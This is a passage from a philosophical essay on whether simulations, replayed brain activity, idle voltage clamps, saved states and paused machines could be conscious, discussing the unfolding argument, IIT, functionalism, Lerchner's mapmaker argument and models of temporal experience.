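Kleiner (2024), in *Topics in Mathematical Consciousness Science*, makes this worry precise. A test compares the experience that a theory predicts with the one that experimenters infer from behaviour or reports. If the two can vary independently, someone can change a system's internals in a way that changes the prediction but not the reports. Kleiner shows that experimenters could then always falsify any minimally informative theory. The structure of most current theories, combined with the reliance on reports, leads to this independence, so the unfolding argument is a problem for far more than IIT. A theory that identified experience with whatever a system reports would avoid the problem, but no report could count against it.

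Others reject the idea that reports are the only evidence. SelfAwarePatterns' *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020) describes how some defenders of IIT object that the argument assumes behaviourism and functionalism from the start. They agree that the two networks are alike in everything that depends on input and output, but in effect make an exception for consciousness. They also think that when we compare a human with a sealed box, we may use what we know about the human's insides.

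This is a reasonable objection to the fourth premise. People first trusted thermometers because the readings agreed with their sense of hot and cold, and later trusted them over that sense. Researchers could similarly test a measure of brain structure on people who can report their experiences, then apply it to systems whose reports they don't trust. Albantakis takes roughly this view, arguing that we can validate a theory only through our own experience, in healthy adults who can report it, and that we need a good theory to go beyond those cases.

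Doerig and colleagues grant that Φ could be a useful indicator of consciousness in humans. They say this is because brains need loops to do a lot of processing inside a skull, so Φ and useful processing tend to rise and fall together. If that is right, we can't use evidence from humans to decide which of the two measures to trust when they diverge, as they do in an unfolded network.

Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, add that IIT undermines its own starting point, which is what people report about their experience. According to IIT, an unfolded brain would make the same reports without having any experience. They conclude that if IIT is true, experience has no causal power and we couldn't trust reports of it.

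The first part of that conclusion doesn't follow. If a stone breaks a window, the stone is the cause even though a hammer could have broken it in the same way. Likewise, in a brain with loops, the causal structure that IIT identifies with experience helps produce the report. The worry about trusting reports is harder to dismiss, because a system could contain one experience and report another, and the theory doesn't explain why our own reports should usually be right.

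A more practical reply is that an experimenter could tell unfolded networks from the originals. *Integrated world modeling theory expanded* says that unfolding a human brain for even a few hundred milliseconds might take more than astronomical resources, and that the result would tend to behave differently from the original when interfered with. In the row of cells, for example, a broken cell directly disrupts one step, whereas a broken gate interferes at every step.

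Doerig and colleagues count electrodes and magnetic pulses as further inputs, so they could ask for a bigger network that also reproduces the effects of any planned interference. That keeps the argument valid in principle, but it also makes the replacement's internal structure more and more like the original's, until the two differ in little except the loops. Philosophers can still ask whether the loops matter, but they will not be able to answer that from reports.

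### Whether the computer contains the simulated causes

In a later paper with the same main title, *Consciousness*, Tononi and Koch argue that even a detailed simulation of a brain lacks the brain's causal power. A simulated giant star doesn't bend space-time around the computer, and they think a simulated brain likewise isn't conscious. The computer itself is real, but to judge whether it is conscious we have to assess its own structure.

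*Against functionalism*, a forum post written as a dialogue between its author's two conflicting intuitions, has a similar example. One voice says that reproducing the causal graph of a bat hitting a ball doesn't reproduce the ball's momentum. The other answers that some things do carry over, since "computations of computations are computations". A simulated calculator really adds, even though a simulated star has no gravity. The two sides disagree about whether experience is more like gravity or addition, so neither comparison settles the question.

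Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, argue that calling something a simulation leaves open what is physically going on in it. They distinguish three relations:

- A machine *simulates* a system if an observer interprets its states as representing the system's states.
- It *implements* a computation if it has the right counterfactuals as well as the right sequence of states.
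- It *realises* the computation if, in addition, those states are real differences within the machine that affect what it does.

They think the third relation is the one that could matter for consciousness. Their earlier theory defined a system's states entirely by its future outputs for every possible input, and they admit it could not distinguish a brain from a lookup table or an unfolded network. Their new version includes the effects of interfering with the system's internal parts. If consciousness depends on that richer structure, a simulation that has the structure is conscious too.

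The small processor lets us test whether simulated causes really exist among memory states. Suppose *a* and *b* are both 1 at the start of a pass, and somebody changes *b* to 0 at various moments:

| When somebody changes *b* to 0 | *a* and *b* at the end of the pass |
|---|---|
| Never | 01 |
| Before instruction 1 | 11 |
| Between instructions 1 and 2 | 01 |
| Between instructions 2 and 3 | 00 |

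Changing *b* before the pass has the same result as changing gate B before a step, and changing it after instruction 2 has the same result as changing gate B just after a step. Changing *b* between instructions 1 and 2 has no effect, because *t* already holds the result and instruction 2 will overwrite *b*. This needn't trouble a functionalist, because a neuron's impulse would also still arrive if we altered the neuron after the impulse had left.

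The functionalist is therefore right that the influences are physically there. A change in *b* alters the next *a* whether or not anyone interprets *b* as a gate. The same change in the player would have no such effect.

But in the processor, unlike in the gates, *a*'s effect on *b* depends on a stored instruction. If somebody rewrites instruction 2, *a* stops affecting *b*, although nobody has touched either bit. In a large simulation, a single piece of circuitry might carry every influence between simulated neurons, one after another, so a fault there could alter all of them. The brain has a separate connection for each influence, and many of them act at once. The program's causal graph doesn't show this difference.

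Kanai and Ma say that anyone who denies consciousness to a simulation must identify a relevant structure that it lacks. IIT can do that, since it requires the physical parts to constrain one another directly as a whole. But IIT still needs a reason, apart from its own starting assumptions, to think that a toothache depends on whether the influences travel along separate wires or take turns on the same one. Kanai and Ma also leave a gap, because they rely on a theory of consciousness to determine which ways of interfering with a system count. The processor and the gates have different causal structures if rewriting an instruction counts, but the same one if only changes to *a* and *b* between passes count.

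## From 2022: recordings of brain activity played back into the brain

Playing a recording back into a brain can change how the brain would respond without changing its wiring, whereas the small processor keeps a program's responses but changes the wiring. The neuroscientists Albert Gidon, Jaan Aru and Matthew Larkum described such a replay in 2022 and simulated a small one in 2025. Others had already imagined computers driven by films of their own activity.

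### Films projected onto computers

The logician Bruno Marchal imagines a computer whose parts signal to one another with light. Somebody films it during a computation that is supposed to produce an experience, and later projects the film back onto it. The film's light lands on each part when a signal would have arrived, so the parts light up in the same order as before even if the signals between them fail.

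In a mailing-list post, Bruno Marchal (2009) argues that anyone who ties consciousness to the computer's physical activity must also tie it to a description of the computation. The film contains the right information but lacks the logical relations between one step and the next. He concludes that consciousness belongs to those relations, which are mathematical rather than physical, and that we would have to derive physics from them. But the film shows at most that the same flashes can have different causes. Someone who thinks experience depends on causes can still tie it to physical activity and say that the film has replaced the relevant causes.

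A later version makes it harder to tell the computer from the film. It uses a grid of cells that follow the rules of the Game of Life and signal by light. Such a grid could in principle simulate a brain. Normally, each cell emits four times as much light as its neighbours need to detect it. When the projector is on, each cell emits twice the necessary amount and the projector adds the same again, so the total brightness doesn't change. Either source alone would be enough. The cells respond only after the light has mixed, and photons of the same wavelength are identical, so nothing distinguishes some of them as the ones that carried the signal.

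Someone who relies on actual causation can say that the cells' light is still a cause, because it would make the difference if the projector were off. But suppose we gradually dim the cells and brighten the projector to keep the total light constant. At some point a cell's own light becomes slightly too dim for its neighbours to detect, so by that test it stops being a cause. Either experience can stop at that point, or causal contributions come in degrees and experience can fade with them.

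### Recording a brain and playing it back

Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022), in *Does brain activity cause consciousness?*, return to Zuboff's story with techniques that extend those of present-day laboratories. They start from the hypothesis that action potentials, the electrical pulses that neurons fire, cause consciousness. A participant sees a green light and presses a button to report it, while instruments record every pulse in her brain. The experimenters then change her brain in three steps:

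1. *Replay.* An electrode at each neuron forces it through its recorded voltages. The technique is called a voltage clamp, and it works by injecting whatever current will hold a cell at a chosen voltage. The neurons that control her hand fire too, so she presses the button again.
2. *Disconnection.* The experimenters use light to block the receptors at every synapse, the junction where one neuron affects another. The electrodes still make each neuron fire on time. The connections to her spinal cord still work, so she presses the button.
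3. *Removal.* Surgeons cut the visual cortex free, then move it away from the rest of the brain, keeping it alive and continuing the replay in both. More cuts would eventually leave every neuron by itself.

After each step, readers have to decide whether she still sees green. If they say no at the first step, they have to explain why the same pulses produced an experience before and don't now. If they say no at the second, they have to explain why blocking receptors matters when it doesn't change any neuron's firing. If they say no at the third, they have to explain why cutting with a scalpel matters when blocking receptors didn't. If they think only the distance matters, they might wonder whether a larger brain affects experience. If they never say no, they have to accept that scattered neurons can see green.

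Gidon and colleagues use the steps to test existing theories. If experience comes from the firing of particular neurons, as Francis Crick and Christof Koch proposed, it should survive all three steps. Theories that identify consciousness with the brain's electromagnetic field imply that experience lasts until the third step, when moving the tissue changes the field. IIT implies that experience ends at the first step, because the clamps prevent the neurons from affecting one another.

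They also think that global workspace theory doesn't rule out experience at any step, because the electrodes could replay the pattern of global broadcasting. This inference seems hasty, because a neuron has to send information to others that can use it in order to broadcast it. Once the synapses are blocked, the neurons only fire as if they had received something.

SelfAwarePatterns' *How much can we change the causality of the brain* reports a Twitter poll in which the neuroscientist Anna Schapiro described a similar case. The brain belongs to someone waving at themselves in a mirror. In the last stage, a mix-up over time zones makes the scattered neurons fire in the wrong order.

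| Stage | Respondents who thought the experience would remain |
|---|---|
| Replay in a whole brain | 70% |
| Synapses blocked | 28% |
| Neurons in different laboratories | 24% |
| Neurons firing in the wrong order | 11% |

The largest drop comes when the synapses are blocked, and spreading the neurons around the world makes little further difference. The poll is evidence about people's intuitions, not about consciousness, but it suggests that many people think the connections between neurons matter more than the distance between them.

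### What a real replay could test

Gidon and colleagues compare the brain with other organs. A simulated stomach digests nothing, but replaying the muscle contractions and enzyme secretions of a real stomach would digest food. Replaying the activity of a heart's cells would likewise pump blood, even if the cells no longer triggered one another. Gidon and colleagues ask why a brain should be different. One answer is that a heart pumps blood whatever makes its muscle contract, whereas experience might depend on what neurons do to one another. The comparison doesn't show whether it does.

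They call a replay a plausible and decisive way to find out whether activity or cause and effect matters for consciousness. It is hard to see how it could be decisive, since the participant presses the button either way. SelfAwarePatterns points out that she would remember nothing of a replay with blocked synapses, because memories seem to depend on changes in synaptic strength. Even if she did remember seeing green, the replay might have created the memory without the experience, just as the final state of Egan's Copy would contain the right memories however the computer produced it.

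The answer would still matter in practice. If researchers replayed the activity of agonising pain in an animal's brain, the animal might suffer, or it might feel nothing while its body showed every sign of agony. Implants that stimulate the visual cortex already let some blind people see. If experience needs neurons to affect one another, adding electrodes could improve this artificial sight up to a point and then start to destroy it.

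### Five neurons and a voltage clamp

In *Does neural computation feel like something?* (2025), the same researchers, Gidon, Aru and Larkum, built a computer model of a replay. They simulated a visual system with five identical neurons, *a* to *e*, and two input nodes. The nodes stand for the lateral geniculate nucleus, which relays signals from the eyes to the visual cortex. One node feeds *a* and the other feeds *b*. The neurons form a ring, and each receives signals from the three before it, so *d* receives signals from *a*, *b* and *c*. Each synapse drops to half its strength after a pulse and then recovers over about a second, which stops the ring from exciting itself endlessly.

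Green light turns on both input nodes, which makes all five neurons fire. Red light turns on one node and makes only *b* fire, and blue light turns on the other and makes only *a* fire. The researchers call this response to different colours "hue-computation". They recorded each neuron's voltage under green light and considered two ways of playing the recordings back.

In a *feedforward replay*, the electrodes ignore what the neurons are doing and overwrite their voltages. This effectively cuts the connections between them. In a *feedback replay*, a voltage clamp compares each neuron's voltage with the recording at every moment and injects current only to correct a difference. Both methods reproduce the same firing, but the feedback replay uses whatever activity is already there:

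| Light | Clamp | Neurons that fire | Current from the clamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Off | All five | None |
| Red | Off | *b* | None |
| Blue | Off | *a* | None |
| None | On | All five | Replaces the signals from both input nodes |
| Red | On | All five | Replaces the missing signal to *a* |
| Green | On | All five | None |

With no light, the clamp injected the same current into *b* that the input node had supplied during the recording. With red light, *b* already had its signal, so the clamp supplied only the signal that *a* lacked. With green light, the network reproduced the recorded activity by itself, and the clamp did nothing.

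In both the first and last rows, all five neurons fire and the clamp supplies no current. The researchers call the clamp "Nothing type I" when it is off and "Nothing type II" when it is on but idle. The firing would differ only if the light changed. Red light would make *b* fire alone if the clamp were off, but all five neurons would fire under any light if it were on. The researchers therefore call the clamp a "counterfactual eraser".

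### From an idle clamp to consciousness

The argument against computational functionalism goes like this:

1. Suppose that carrying out the hue-computation makes the subject conscious of the hue.
2. With the clamp on, the network goes through one fixed sequence whatever the light, so it no longer carries out that computation.
3. So switching on the clamp changes or ends the experience.
4. But under green light, the clamp injects no current, and the neurons affect one another just as they did without it.
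5. So a device that does nothing to a brain can change or end an experience.

The researchers treat the hue computation as a placeholder and invite readers to substitute a global workspace or any other computation they think matters. Readers therefore don't have to believe that five simulated neurons see green.

The simulation shows that the clamp can stay idle while preventing every other response. Every voltage would be the same whether or not the network had experiences, so the simulation doesn't measure experience. It also can't confirm the first and third steps, which come from a theory of consciousness.

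A clamp in a living brain would also rarely be idle, because living neurons are noisy and, unlike the simulation, can't repeat a run exactly. Gidon and colleagues say that the replay would have to cancel the new noise and put back the recorded noise, which means injecting current. We could set the clamp to ignore small differences, but these might build up until it had to act. This is a practical obstacle to a perfect Nothing type II in a person, but it doesn't refute the argument for a deterministic machine.

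Because the two-cell machine is deterministic, we can add a clamp, a device that stores the recording 10, 11, 01, compares the cells with it after each step, and immediately flips any cell that differs. If the machine starts at 10 and nobody interferes, the clamp never flips anything. This is almost the reverse of Maudlin's Olympia, in which a recorded sequence produces the activity and the parts that could follow the program are idle.

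| | What sets the cells during the run | What would set them if somebody changed a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Two-cell machine | Its own links | Its own links |
| Machine with an idle clamp | Its own links | The recording |
| Player with a spare linkage | The recording | The spare linkage |
| Player | The recording | The recording |

Anyone who thinks the full set of counterfactuals matters has to consider the player with a spare linkage a better candidate for consciousness than the machine with an idle clamp. Relying on actual causation reverses that ranking, which seems much more natural.

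### Whether the clamp changes the brain's program

The second step of the argument assumes that the clamp is part of the system that does the computing. Gidon and colleagues defend this with a Turing machine version. A device compares what the machine reads and writes with a recording, and overrides anything that differs. Given a different tape, the machine can no longer reach the states it would have reached without the device. They conclude that the device has become part of the machine's rule, even on a run when it overrides nothing.

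The machine and the device together do follow a different rule, but the clamp doesn't seem to have changed the program of the brain alone. Gidon and colleagues say that the clamp alters neither the molecular structure of the brain nor the interactions between the neurons. Each neuron therefore still tends to respond to its inputs as before, and the clamp only masks that tendency, as packing keeps a glass from breaking without making it less fragile.

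A functionalist can't appeal only to the neurons' tendencies, because the neurons also keep these during a feedforward replay, when the electrodes overwrite everything they do. If having the tendencies were enough, that replay would leave the experience unchanged too. The functionalist needs to add that the tendencies must actually affect what the neurons do. Under green light with an idle clamp, they do, since a pulse in *a* travels to *d* and helps make it fire, just as it would without a clamp.

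The argument therefore doesn't refute a functionalist who relies on actual causation. Gidon and colleagues need a similar view of causation for their own fourth step. They say they rely on a mechanistic account, in which one thing causes another through a physical process, rather than a counterfactual account. On the simplest counterfactual account, an idle clamp does change what causes what, because *d* would have fired even without the pulses from the other neurons.

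It may be possible to describe the actual causes without mentioning what else could have happened. In the message that Marchal was answering, Jesse Mazer proposes listing every event that occurred and asking which of them follow from which others, given the laws of nature. For the idle clamp, the list could include the pulses that reached *d* and the absence of current from the electrode. Together with the laws and *d*'s state at the time, these imply that *d* fires. The same inference works when the clamp is off. It fails in a feedforward replay, because there *d*'s voltage follows from the electrode's action, whatever the other neurons send. Mazer's proposal would still need a rule about what goes on the list. If we add the clamp's recording and wiring, they also imply that *d* fires, and the idle clamp seems to be a second cause.

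Gidon and colleagues mention an argument about moral responsibility that follows the same pattern. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt imagined a man, Jones, with a device in his brain that will force him to commit an immoral act if he decides against it. Jones chooses to commit the act, so the device never intervenes. Frankfurt concluded that Jones is responsible although he couldn't have done otherwise. The researchers ask whether a functionalist could still hold Jones responsible if the device were an idle clamp on every neuron, since he might no longer be conscious. If only actual causes count, an idle device removes neither his responsibility nor his experience.

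Under red light, the clamp supplies one missing signal, and the pulses then spread through the ring much as they do under green light. On this view, the subject should therefore experience green, or something very close to it. Gidon and colleagues say something similar about green glasses, which turn every colour green before it reaches the network and leave the computation behind the experience intact. If the neurons are disconnected, however, the clamp must supply all the signals they used to get from one another. The injected current roughly indicates how much of the activity the clamp causes.

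This also changes the 2022 thought experiment. Gidon and colleagues say that in the first step the replay removes cause and effect between the neurons. But suppose a feedback clamp carries out the replay, and the participant's brain starts in the same state as it did during the recording. The clamp may then need to supply only the signals from her eyes, as in the simulation with no light, and her neurons could produce the rest of the activity. The actual causes would then mostly survive the first step and disappear at the second, when the electrodes have to produce all the activity. A functionalist who relies on actual causation could then agree with the majority in Schapiro's poll at both steps.

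### Why IIT accepts the result

Gidon and colleagues say that the idle clamp is counterintuitive for IIT too, but not a formal challenge to it. In IIT, consciousness depends on how neurons could affect one another, and the clamp removes those possible effects. The theory therefore implies that consciousness would be greatly reduced even if every neuron fired as before.

We can check this with the two-cell machine and the simplified test. In state 10, the machine without a clamp scores one bit. With the clamp on, the cells end up in state 11 whichever link we cut, so the cut makes no difference and the score falls to zero. This calculation treats the clamp as a fixed condition that changes how the cells behave. Gidon and colleagues also treat the clamp as separate from the neural network, partly because it reacts much faster than neurons do.

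So IIT is consistent, but it also implies that an idle device could end an experience, which the researchers consider absurd when they argue against functionalism. This conclusion counts against both theories if it is absurd, and if IIT's defenders can accept it, so can a functionalist who requires the full set of counterfactuals.

Gidon and colleagues suggest that experience might depend instead on "natural counterfactuals", meaning how the brain's material would respond to changes such as those in temperature, acidity or pressure. Nobody could remove these without changing the brain's structure or dynamics, so the proposal avoids the problem of the idle clamp. But if how the brain would have responded to red light is irrelevant to seeing green, it is unclear why how it would have responded to a fever should be relevant.

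### Computation that depends on its material

Aru and the neuroscientist Borjan Milinkovic have since developed a related view, biological computationalism, which they set out in *On biological and artificial consciousness* (2026). The paper's abstract, reproduced in New Savanna's *Biological computationalism (why computers won't be conscious)* (2025), describes two features they consider essential to how brains compute.

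The first feature is that the brain's processing is "scale-inseparable". Milinkovic and Aru, like EuanMcLean, think the brain lacks the clean division between levels that engineers build into chips. What happens at each level, from molecules to cells to whole networks, depends on the others, and they think this saves energy. The second feature is that the brain combines discrete events, such as pulses, with continuously varying quantities in its fluids. They conclude that today's AI systems are unlikely to have conscious processing like that of living brains.

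On Milinkovic and Aru's view, a system without carbon or living cells could be conscious if it carried out the right kind of computation, according to Neuroscience News' *Consciousness May Require a New Kind of Computation*. But they deny that we can separate this computation from the physical process and run it on any machine.

Burgess notes in The Debrief that the paper is purely theoretical and reports no experiments. A 2025 post by The NESS, a sceptics' society, objects that the brain's continuous chemistry and processes on many scales may be incidental to consciousness. Hearts and livers have these features too, so someone has to explain why they would produce experience in a brain.

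The continuous quantities raise the same question as small differences in a brain's temperature. If a digital simulation's rounding errors made no lasting difference to what any neuron did, it would be odd if they determined whether the simulation had experience. Milinkovic and Aru could answer that experience depends on the continuous process itself, but that answer no longer rests on what the process computes, so they would need another reason to believe it.

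### Lerchner's mapmaker

In *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), Alexander Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that a computer could simulate consciousness but its program could never make it conscious, because computation is a description that depends on somebody who is already conscious. He states that the paper doesn't represent his employer's views (PPC Land, *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious*, 2026).

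Lerchner starts from the usual idea that implementing a computation involves mapping a machine's physical states onto the computation's states. He accepts that a circuit may settle into a stable voltage by itself, but he says that treating a range of voltages as the symbol 1 takes a "mapmaker", an experiencing agent who decides which differences to ignore. For example, a change from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a real event in the circuit but may make no difference to the computation. He also thinks the computation's states are concepts that the mapmaker has formed from experience. He concludes that consciousness has to come before computation and can't be its product.

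To show that the physics doesn't determine which mapping is right, he imagines a device that goes through a series of voltages. The series represents a melody under one mapping, and the melody backwards or a stream of stock prices under others.

This is a good argument against the view that stored data is enough, but a weaker one against a view based on causes. Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, reply that Lerchner conflates the labels with the organisation they describe. Whether a voltage opens a gate does not depend on the convention of calling it "1". They answer the point about the melody much as Chalmers answered Putnam, by arguing that a single series of states leaves out how the mechanism would respond if somebody interfered.

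We can see this by exchanging the labels 0 and 1 in the two-cell machine. A's next value is then 1 if the two cells currently match and 0 if they differ, so we would have to write a different rule for A and give the computation a different name. But the machine itself doesn't change. Each voltage in A still leads to the same voltage in B, and each pair of voltages still leads to the same next pair.

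Lerchner also points out that a logic gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, not because something hurts. A neuron likewise fires when its voltage gets high enough, whether or not its owner is in pain. If this shows that the content of a computation has no effect, it seems to show that pain has no effect either. Lerchner would say that pain is physically part of what happens in the brain. A functionalist can say the same about a computer, so Lerchner needs some further difference between brains and computers.

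Lerchner finds that difference in the organism. The living body itself divides its surroundings into the distinctions that matter to it, so nobody outside the brain has to label its states. But then a physical system can draw distinctions without an outside mapmaker, which raises the question of why no computer could. *Computation Enables Action*, a post on LessWrong, dismisses Lerchner's conclusion as absurd because there is nothing magical about biological brains. This doesn't fully answer him, since he allows that an artificial system with the right physical constitution could be conscious. However, he doesn't explain which constitutions are right. He says that his argument doesn't require a complete theory of consciousness, but without at least part of one, he can't show that every computer lacks what an organism has.

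Bishop (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, agrees with much of Lerchner's conclusion but says earlier writers, including Searle, anticipated it. He proposes that consciousness depends on self-organising physical processes that draw on a metabolism, and he leaves open whether something artificial could have them. He also answers the appeal to mechanisms by arguing that even if a description has to match the parts of a mechanism, somebody still chooses where the system ends and which differences between its states count.

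Ma and Kanai grant that scientists make such choices, but say that the choices don't create the causes they pick out. That seems right, and it answers Lerchner's claim that all computation depends on a mapmaker. The choice of boundary is harder to dismiss. Ma and Kanai identify a system's organisation by how it would respond to interference, and an idle clamp changes those responses without changing what any neuron does. If the clamp is counted as outside the system, the organisation is still there and the subject can go on seeing green, but if it is counted as inside, the organisation is gone.

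## Up to 2026: whether saved states can be paused, copied, reordered and joined into a stream

A voltage clamp plays saved activity back into the brain that produced it. Someone could also leave the saved states on a disk, load them into another machine, or join them to states saved from somebody else. In each case we can ask whether there is any experience, whether the experiences belong to one stream, and whether they belong to the same person. The answers can differ. For example, two people in a room both have experiences, but not in a single stream.

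### How long an experience has to last

If we save the two-cell machine's state at one step, we get a pair of digits, such as 11. Whether a saved state of a brain could be an experience depends partly on whether an experience can fit into a moment. When a friend waves, we seem to see the arm moving. But if we are only ever aware of the present, and the present has no length, it is hard to see how we could be aware of any change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Consciousness* (2010) describes three main models of experienced time:

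- On the *cinematic* model, each experience is like a still frame of a film, and a stream is a succession of frames.
- On the *retentional* model, each experience is momentary but represents a short stretch of time, including what has just happened.
- On the *extensional* model, an experience itself takes time and has earlier and later parts.

On the cinematic model, a single state is long enough for a complete experience but not for an experience of movement, so its defenders have to explain why we seem to see the arm move.

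On the retentional model, a single state could contain an experience of movement. The two-cell machine has a very simple kind of retention, because B always holds A's previous digit. In state 11, B's digit shows that A held 1 a step earlier, but only because the machine's rule copies A's old digit into B. If the rule made the new B the opposite of the old A, the same 11 would show that A had held 0. So even if an experience fits into one state, we may need the program as well as the saved digits to know what it is an experience of.

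On the extensional model, the parts of an experience happen one after another, so a single state is too short to be an experience. In *Welfare and Felt Duration*, Mogensen (2023) notes that estimates of the "specious present", the short stretch that we experience as happening now, are typically below a second. A file could hold every state from such a stretch, but it would hold them all at once rather than in succession.

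According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Temporal Consciousness*, some defenders of the first two models also think each experience lasts a short time, because neurons take time to work. For them too, the state at one instant might be too short to be an experience.

The models also differ on what joining states could achieve. If someone hears the notes C and D in two entirely separate experiences, they do not experience D following C. On the cinematic model, a stream is never more than a series of such separate experiences. To experience the succession, the retentional model requires that the state in which the person hears D also represent C, and the extensional model requires that both notes be parts of one longer experience. Putting two saved states in order might therefore produce two experiences without an experience of change.

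Theories of the brain give little help with this choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kent and Wittmann argue that most leading theories deal only with processes shorter than about 300 milliseconds. Tononi and Koch do take a side for IIT, saying that each experience covers about a hundred milliseconds and that the apparently continuous stream is really a series of "snapshots". Hoerl, in *Temporal experience and the philosophy of perception*, warns that the three models are surprisingly hard to tell apart when examined closely.

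### Consciousness as an activity

*Computational Dynamic Monism* (O'Reilly-Shah, 2026) argues that consciousness must extend over time, which would mean that no single state could be an experience. On this view, consciousness is a process in networks that have feedback loops and can change their own connections. In the essay *Consciousness Is a Verb*, O'Reilly-Shah objects to asking why a particular arrangement of matter produces experience, because the question assumes that experience is a property of an arrangement rather than an activity.

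The activity is a form of "delay coordinate embedding", which uses successive values of one measurement to work out a system's full state. Suppose we can see only cell A. If A holds 1, the machine could be in state 10 or 11. If A also held 1 a step earlier, then B must hold 1 now, so the machine is in state 11. Two successive values of A always determine the whole state. Closer to Truth's *O'Reilly-Shah's State Space Theory and Computational Dynamic Monism* describes the brain as using feedback to reconstruct the history of its own states and its surroundings.

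In the two-cell machine, B keeps the earlier value of A. Making this record takes a step, but the single state 11 then contains it, and we can copy that state to a disk. A brain's need to gather information over time therefore doesn't show that an experience takes time, because a momentary state could contain the result. O'Reilly-Shah can answer that the experience is the gathering, not its result. That would rule out experience in a saved state, but it assumes that experience is the activity, which the mathematics of embedding doesn't establish.

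Requiring temporal extension doesn't exclude the two-cell player either, because playing 10, 11, 01 can take as long as running the program. To exclude the player, O'Reilly-Shah needs the other part of the theory, which requires a network whose parts affect one another.

### Whether the parts must occur together

In *A Mind Cannot Be Smeared Across Time*, Bennett (2026) instead requires the ingredients of an experience to occur together. Seeing a red ball, for example, seems to involve seeing its colour and shape together. Bennett shows that all the ingredients of such an experience can occur within a period without ever occurring together.

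The two-cell machine gives an example. As it goes through 10, 11 and 01, B holds 0 at the first step and A holds 0 at the third, but they never both hold 0. If ◇ means "at some time during the cycle", then

◇(A = 0) and ◇(B = 0) are both true, but ◇(A = 0 and B = 0) is false.

Bennett distinguishes StrongSync, on which the ingredients of a unified experience must be present together, from WeakSync, on which they need only occur within the same short window. The version of *A Mind Cannot Be Smeared Across Time* published by the AAAI, an association for AI research, calls these positions Chord and Arpeggio, since the notes of a chord sound together and those of an arpeggio one after another.

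Bennett thinks evidence from brains makes WeakSync less plausible, because consciousness seems to depend on synchronised activity and on effective connections between regions. If StrongSync is true, a computer that does strictly one thing at a time can't have any experience that needs two or more parts to contribute simultaneously.

The evidence may have another explanation. If synchrony helps parts of a brain influence one another, a brain that loses synchrony also loses some of that influence, and either loss could end the experience.

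It is also unclear what counts as contributing. The small processor that simulates the two-cell machine changes one memory bit at a time, but *a* and *b* hold their digits simultaneously. If holding a digit counts, the processor can pass Bennett's test. If a part contributes only while it is changing, the processor fails, but then we need a reason why a steady value that other parts of the machine are using can't be part of an experience. StrongSync can't be the only requirement either, since a disk holds all the digits of a saved state at once.

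### An unread file and a display

Suppose somebody saves 10, 11, 01 to a disk and never opens the file. Changing the first entry to 00 would leave the second at 11. If the file held a brain's trace instead, it would be like the finished pages of Einstein's book, which contain an experience only if stored data is enough for one.

A commenter on *The conscious tape* asks whether we should switch on a dormant machine that matters morally but has no inputs. If we should, perhaps we could just increase a counter and say that the machine is running, because without inputs its starting state and the number of steps determine its later state. If we needn't switch it on, the commenter suggests, we might as well destroy it, because it would still exist as a mathematical object.

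Another commenter replies that nobody would think starting a stopwatch cured a patient in a coma, or that we could destroy the patient because a mathematical description would remain.

The counter fails because it performs none of the machine's computation. As in Durham's scrambled trial, we would almost certainly have to run a simulated brain's program to find out what state the number stood for. Someone who denies that a file is conscious can still have a good reason to keep it. A dormant machine might have experiences if somebody switched it on later, and destroying the only copy of its state would prevent that.

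Displaying the saved states on a screen gives them an order in time but doesn't make one state cause the next, so it has the same problem as a replay. On the view that the file already contains the experience, the display seems to add nothing, and showing the states in the wrong order should make no difference either, as the dust theory implies.

### A machine in pieces for 999 years

Maudlin extends his example of a computer that performs one step every thousand years. For 999 of those years its parts lie scattered, and somebody puts them together only for the next step. This doesn't change the computer's computational description either, so by the sufficiency claim it can still have a toothache.

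We can also stop the two-cell machine at 11, take out its cells and keep them in separate drawers. Each cell still holds its digit. When we put them back, the machine goes to 01, as it would have without the interruption. If somebody had opened B's drawer and changed its 1 to 0, the machine would have resumed at 10 and gone to 11. So the earlier state affects the later one through the digits stored in the drawers, even though the cells can't affect each other while they are there.

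Taking a machine apart therefore needn't break the connection between one step and the next, but it doesn't follow that the toothache continues while the machine is in pieces. On Maudlin's supervenience thesis, what happens in the drawers determines what the machine experiences at that time, and nothing happens there that wouldn't happen to two spare cells that had never been connected. If the spare cells have no toothache, the machine has none either until it is reassembled. In a billion-year process, the experience would then fall within the years when the machine is assembled, which total at most a million.

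The machine's states still depend on one another in the right order after a pause, so someone who thinks this dependence joins experiences can say that the later experiences belong to the same stream, which has very long gaps. On the extensional model, however, a pause might fall in the middle of an experience. Defenders of that model would have to say whether the two halves can still make one experience or whether the parts have to be close together in time.

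The same difficulty arises for Bennett's weaker position, that the ingredients have to occur within a window. Maudlin's machine can never fit two steps into a window of a tenth of a second by the clock, but the thousand years make no difference if we measure the window in steps of the program. A computational functionalist would naturally prefer to count steps, but the evidence comes from brains, where steps and seconds increase together.

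### What stopping a human brain can tell us

Surgeons already come close to pausing a brain. Some operations on the aorta require them to stop blood flow to the whole body. In deep hypothermic circulatory arrest, they first cool the patient, typically to between 14 and 20 °C, to protect the brain. At that temperature, electrodes on the scalp may detect no brain activity. The surgeons may then stop the circulation for around half an hour. Patients who recover without brain damage still know who they are and remember their lives before the operation.

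Their memories must have survived in the brain's structure, such as the connections between neurons, because no continuing pattern of electrical activity preserved them. A person's experiences can therefore restart from stored structure and include memories of what came before.

This gives no sign that the stored structure was having experiences in the meantime. It doesn't prove that there were none either, because a brain with no electrical activity couldn't have formed a memory of them. The patients are also under an anaesthetic, so we would expect them to be unconscious anyway. The pause is also incomplete, since cooling slows the brain's chemistry without stopping it. But anyone who thinks that any interruption in the brain's activity ends one person's life and starts another's has to accept that this happens to these patients.

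### Running fast, slowly or in bursts

A run that is paused between steps can go through the same states in the same total time as a slow run. Suppose a program takes a thousand steps. One computer spends a second on each step, while another performs each step in a millisecond and sits idle for the rest of the second. Both take about 17 minutes. If there is experience only while a step is taking place, the first computer has about 17 minutes of it and the second has one second.

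Some evidence suggests that the contents of human experience change in discrete jumps. Mogensen points out that this doesn't imply that consciousness switches off between jumps. Consciousness might work like a liquid-crystal display, which holds one image until the next arrives.

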